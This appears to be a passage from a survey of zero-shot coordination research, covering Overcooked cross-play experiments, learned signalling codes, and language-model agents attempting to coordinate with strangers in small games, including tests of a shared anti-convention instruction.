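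Both groups trained for the same number of steps. An agent in the second group never learns alongside a stranger, so it cannot learn a stranger's signals directly, but it must cope with the situations that strangers create, such as plates left on an unusual counter. This training should raise cross-play scores if unfamiliar situations cause the failure, but not if clashing conventions do.

| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play, own copy | Ordinary self-play, cross-play | Extra starting states, own copy | Extra starting states, cross-play |
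|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In two kitchens, ordinary agents already worked well with partners they had not trained with. In the other three, the extra states raised cross-play scores by 55 to 102 points, and no pair still failed completely. Gessler and colleagues conclude that Overcooked agents fail with new partners mostly because they have seen too few situations, and that the game is therefore a poor test of coordination.

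The evidence for this is strongest in Forced Coordination, where the gap almost disappeared. In the Coordination Ring, a gap of 71 points remained, more than three soups at 20 points each. Part of that gap reflects better play rather than failure, because some of the agents trained on extra states found a faster way to play and scored around 300 with their own copies.

The experiment also separates the two explanations less cleanly than it seems to, because the ten runs are no longer independent. The stored states come from games among the same ten agents. If most of these agents happened to walk clockwise around the ring, most stored states would show cooks partway through a clockwise lap, and training from those states could push the remaining agents to walk clockwise too. Some of the improvement might then come from this shared habit.

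The gap in Overcooked depends as much on the training settings as on the game. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports scores for plain independent PPO with ten seeds. In Cramped Room, its agents scored 253 with copies of themselves and 187 in cross-play, a gap of 66 points where Gessler and colleagues found 2 with the same general method. In the Coordination Ring, the scores were 287 and 41. Forkel and colleagues closed the gap in all five kitchens by using a high entropy coefficient.

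### Kitchens with a hidden recipe

Gessler and colleagues then built OvercookedV2, in which players need to communicate. Each cook sees only the nearby part of the kitchen, the recipe varies, and only one cook can see the indicator that displays it. Delivering the right dish earns 20 points and delivering a wrong one can cost 20. The new kitchens come in three types:

- In the grounded kitchens, the informed cook can pay to press a button that shows the partner the recipe.
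- In the test-time kitchens, there is no button, but the players learn whether each delivery was correct, so strangers could work out a code as they play.
- In the demonstration kitchens, the partner has to infer the recipe from the ingredients that the informed cook puts into the pot.

The table gives self-play scores followed by cross-play scores for the simpler kitchen of each type, with ten seeds per method. Other-Play relabels the ingredients here. The last method trains an agent to play with a group of self-play agents and their earlier versions.

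| Method | Grounded | Test-time | Demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 154 / −55 | 145 / −81 | 172 / 36 |
| Extra starting states | 156 / −17 | 161 / −55 | 170 / 112 |
| Other-Play | 122 / 4 | 121 / −3 | 149 / 47 |
| Trained with a group | 64 / 46 | 35 / 6 | 22 / 1 |

Ordinary self-play agents scored below 0 with strangers in two of these kitchens, worse than two cooks who stood still. Recordings show that the agents relied on signals they had learned in self-play. For example, an agent might put an ingredient on the middle counter to tell its partner the recipe. With a stranger, the pair stalled or kept delivering the wrong dish.

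Extra starting states helped greatly in the demonstration kitchen, where the informed cook's ingredients already reveal the recipe and separately trained partners mainly have to cope with each other's movements. In the larger demonstration kitchen, they raised cross-play scores only from 40 to 60. In the grounded and test-time kitchens, the gap between self-play and cross-play stayed above 140 points, and cross-play scores varied so much between pairs that the small gains may be due to chance.

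This is consistent with a clash of conventions but does not quite prove one. The agents in these kitchens have memory, and a stored state apparently contains the position of every object but not the cook's memory of preceding moves. Extra starting states may therefore prepare these agents less well than they prepared the memoryless agents in the original kitchens.

None of the four methods solved the new kitchens. Training with a group produced small gaps between self-play and cross-play scores, mostly because the agents played badly with everyone. The test-time kitchens are hard for any method that fixes an agent's behaviour in advance, because two agents that have not trained together can succeed there only by adjusting to each other.

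### Learned signalling codes

Some researchers train agents to invent a code using messages that have no meaning at the start. In *Exploring Zero-Shot Emergent Communication in Embodied Multi-Agent Populations* (2020), independently trained pairs learned very different messages for the same intentions. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) argues that fixed codes from separate runs should match only by chance, and reports that agents communicated better with strangers after training with a randomised channel. The method resembles Other-Play, which scrambles the colours.

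*Emergence, Not Bandwidth* (2026) measured the effect with 25 seeds and all 600 ordered pairs of different seeds. Agents succeeded in 98.0% of trials with their training partners and in 14.4% with partners from other runs. The paper's theory predicts that the best codes differ only by a relabelling of the messages in each context, so translating between two runs should restore communication. But the best translation the researchers could construct left at least 77% of the gap, at 95% confidence.

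The result suggests that the runs did not simply choose different words for the same things, though a better translation may exist. The messages partly named a location and partly directed the receiver's movement, and runs that mixed these differently would have no exact translation between them. Swapping labels also could not fix the mismatch between Hanabi agents that marked playable cards by rank and those that marked them by colour.

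*Learning Multi-Agent Communication with Contrastive Learning* (2023) paired agents in two further communication tasks and found that partners trained by different methods did particularly badly together. *Drawing with Strangers* (2026) found that agents that communicate by sketching were easier for other groups to understand if they had trained in larger populations.

### Language models as players

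In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, language-model agents played from a written description of the rules and payoffs, without training on the games. The paper compares one answer from a language model to one training run in ordinary self-play.

Researchers tested two kinds of agent. A code agent reads the rules once and writes a Python program for both players. Running that program gives the self-play score, and pairing one player's half with the other player's half from a separately written program gives a cross-play score. A text agent is told which player it is and what it has seen, then picks one action at a time. It never states a complete policy, so the researchers count play between two instances of the same model as self-play, although the instances may not agree.

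The analogy is limited because two training runs start from unrelated random weights, while two answers from one model come from the same weights. The researchers also used the setting that makes answers least random, so agreement between two programs mostly shows how consistently one model answers. Pairing different models better imitates independent developers, though they probably learned from much of the same text. A training run also adjusts to its scores over many games, whereas a code agent gets no feedback and may write a program that fails even when paired with a copy of itself.

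The goals also differ. Self-play rewards an agent only for its score with a copy of itself, while the researchers told the language models to coordinate with independent partners. Using an arbitrary code is therefore a mistake for the models.

Nine small games test different kinds of agreement. The table gives the average scores of code agents from Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. Scores are comparable only within a row.

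| Game | What the players must settle | Program with itself | Two programs from one model | Programs from different models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | What a light means | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 |
| Ad-hoc conventions | What a shape means, over ten rounds | 96.3 | 76.2 | 25.5 |
| The same, permuted signals | The same, with the signals scrambled in an unknown way | 73.4 | 54.8 | 51.2 |
| Tiny Hanabi | How a move reveals a card, with one best code | 9.48 | 7.40 | 6.48 |
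| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | The same, with two equally good codes | 9.87 | 9.53 | 9.53 |
| Brittle Bridge | Who crosses a fragile bridge first | −184.6 | −86.3 | −146.9 |
| Narrow Tunnel | Who goes through first | −11.5 | −24.2 | −21.8 |
| Matrix game | Which of many equally good cells to pick | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Permuted levers | Which lever to pull, over ten rounds | 4.6 | 6.1 | 5.5 |

The middle score column is uncertain because it is based on only three pairs of programs per model. The bridge scores are low because a collapse subtracts 1,000 points, and some programs caused one even in self-play.

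In the lever game, an agent can do worse with a copy of itself than with a different partner, which reverses the usual pattern. Each player sees the levers under scrambled numbers and can observe which one the partner pulled. If they pull different levers and both then switch to the partner's, they fail to match again. They match when one switches and the other repeats its choice.

### Cat and dog with language models

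This version of the cat and dog game uses the original payoffs, so revealing the pet deducts 5 points and leaves the team with a guaranteed 5. Gemini 3 Pro, playing as a text agent, consistently turned the light on for a cat, which let it coordinate with itself. It wrote in its reasoning that nothing favoured this code over the reverse, then adopted it to try for the full 10 points. In one game, GPT-5.2 played Bob and reasoned that "on" was the natural signal for a dog, because turning on a light resembles a warning. Mixed pairs scored well below 5 on average.

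Many failures did not involve two clashing codes. Given the same position 100 times each, Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral-14B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned the light on regardless of which animal they saw, so the light gave Bob no information. Two instances of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged −0.75 over 100 games, with a standard error of 0.99, about what random guessing would score. The smaller Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think found the best strategy for playing with strangers. When playing Alice, they revealed the pet, and when playing Bob, they declined to guess from the light.

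The researchers then changed only the wording. One version replaced the on and off signals with a red and a blue light, and another gave the whole description in German. The payoffs stayed the same, so a player who reasoned only from the rules would not change its behaviour. With coloured lights, GPT models revealed the pet more often, while Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think revealed it less often. The German version made Qwen3-14B end the game early even more often. These tests used only text agents.

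When told that its partner was an identical copy, GPT-5.2 revealed the pet in about 5% of cases, down from about 75%. In the rest, it turned the light on for either animal, so its partner could not tell from the light which animal it was. Knowing that the partner was a copy should have helped, because a model with a stable idea of the natural code could then use it safely. Instead, GPT-5.2 became more willing to use the light without having a consistent code for it.

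### When words help and when they compete

Language models can use the names of things, which most game-playing agents cannot. In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, a two-player game distinct from MacQueen and Wright's three-player Tiny Hanabi, the first player can use a move to signal which card they hold. Moves A and C can stand for cards 1 and 2 in either order, and either convention earns 10 if both players use it. Move B guarantees 8 without a convention. Code agents from different models nearly always paired A with 1 and C with 2, so they averaged 9.53 with each other. A method that ignores names could get only 8.

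The original game has slightly different payoffs, and only the reverse code, A for 2 and C for 1, always earns 10. Some programs found this code, but others followed alphabetical order or a variant of it, the same habit that produced agreement in the other game. Pairs of different models averaged 6.48, below the 8 that the safe move guarantees.

Alphabetical order also doesn't guarantee a shared convention. In the cat and dog game, many programs matched "cat" with "on", while others read "off" and "on" as 0 and 1 and matched "cat" with "off". In German, *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat), so the order of the animals is reversed. In ad-hoc conventions, Grok 4.1 Fast used the order in which the prompt listed the signals, so a square meant blue. Gemini 3 Pro sorted them alphabetically, so a circle meant blue. Each program earned the full 100 points when paired with itself, but the two would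 misread every signal if paired together.

Text agents did better in Hint-Guess, a game where one player shows a card from their hand to indicate a target card in the partner's hand. They matched the human average of about 0.75 and used the same kinds of inference as people, such as choosing the most similar card. Code agents did poorly because they sorted the cards and paired them by position. Text agents occasionally did this too. In one game, Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed a card identical to the target, but Grok 4.1 Fast picked a different card by its place in a sorted list.

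In a small version of Hanabi with three colours, three ranks and one life, text agents scored well below the 7.7 out of 9 that high-entropy PPO agents reach. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro hinted all of its partner's 1s to get a red 1 played. The partner, GPT-5.2, assumed that only useful cards would be hinted, played an older yellow 1 that the team no longer needed, and lost the game.

*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) reports a milder result for full Hanabi. It put one Grok 3 Mini agent, which averages 14.9 when playing with copies of itself, in teams of o4-mini agents, which average 11.3. The mixed teams scored between the two, without the collapse that self-play agents show in cross-play. The paper calls this evidence preliminary. According to *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, *Sparks* also does not score lost games as zero, which can hide much of the damage from misread hints.

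### A shared instruction

Independent developers who cannot agree on a code might still agree on a general principle. The researchers wrote a short instruction for agents to reject any action that relies on an arbitrary convention. The agent should ask whether an equivalent signalling code could replace its own, and whether the players' roles could be swapped. This instruction resembles the general ideas that Treutlein and colleagues would let designers share.

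In the cat and dog game, the instruction worked almost perfectly for text agents. Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2 scored 5 in every game with copies of themselves. In a later test with four models, mixed pairs averaged 2.9 without the instruction and always scored 5 with it. The instruction lowered the rate of serious failures in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2.

The researchers also tried showing the models worked examples of good coordination from other games. Mixed pairs averaged 4.8 with the examples, nearly the same as with the instruction, but the researchers judged the examples substantially worse. The examples were less reliable, with some pairings still scoring as low as −1, though each pairing played only five games.

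The instruction made agents too cautious in games where they could safely build a code. In ad-hoc conventions, players can learn what a signal means from earlier rounds. Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 out of 100 without the instruction. With it, both text agents revealed the answer in every round and scored exactly 50. On the fragile bridge, players sometimes waited for each other indefinitely, because the role of going first could be swapped. Grok 4.1 Fast's failure rate rose from 14% to 30%, but its average score improved from −150 to −16 because a long wait loses far fewer points than a collapse.

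For code agents, the instruction raised the score that different models earned together in the cat and dog game from −0.51 to 4.46, but did little in most other games. In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, it lowered that score from 9.53 to 7.10, which is less than the safe move earns. The models had been agreeing on alphabetical order, which worked, and the instruction discouraged that convention.

The researchers also let a language model revise the instruction repeatedly, keeping versions that raised cross-play scores in cat and dog and on the bridge. The resulting instruction tells agents to prefer actions that make sense under several interpretations a partner might have. It outperformed the handwritten version when Grok 4.1 Fast played as a text agent, and brought modest gains when code agents from different models played together.

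### Stronger models

More capable models did not reliably coordinate better. Qwen3-Max-Thinking did much worse in the cat and dog game than the far smaller Qwen3-14B. GPT-5.6 Sol revealed the pet in 6% to 11% of cases, depending on how much reasoning it was allowed, while the older GPT-5.2 revealed it in about 75%.

More reasoning had opposite effects on different models. GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.23 with low reasoning effort to 0.86 with high effort, because longer reasoning more often led it to act as though a shared code existed when none did. Claude Opus 5 never revealed the pet at low effort but did so 74% of the time at high effort, and Grok 4.5's rate rose from 26% to 49%. These percentages cover only Alice's choice in a single game, and both models still chose the light in a quarter to a half of cases at their highest setting.
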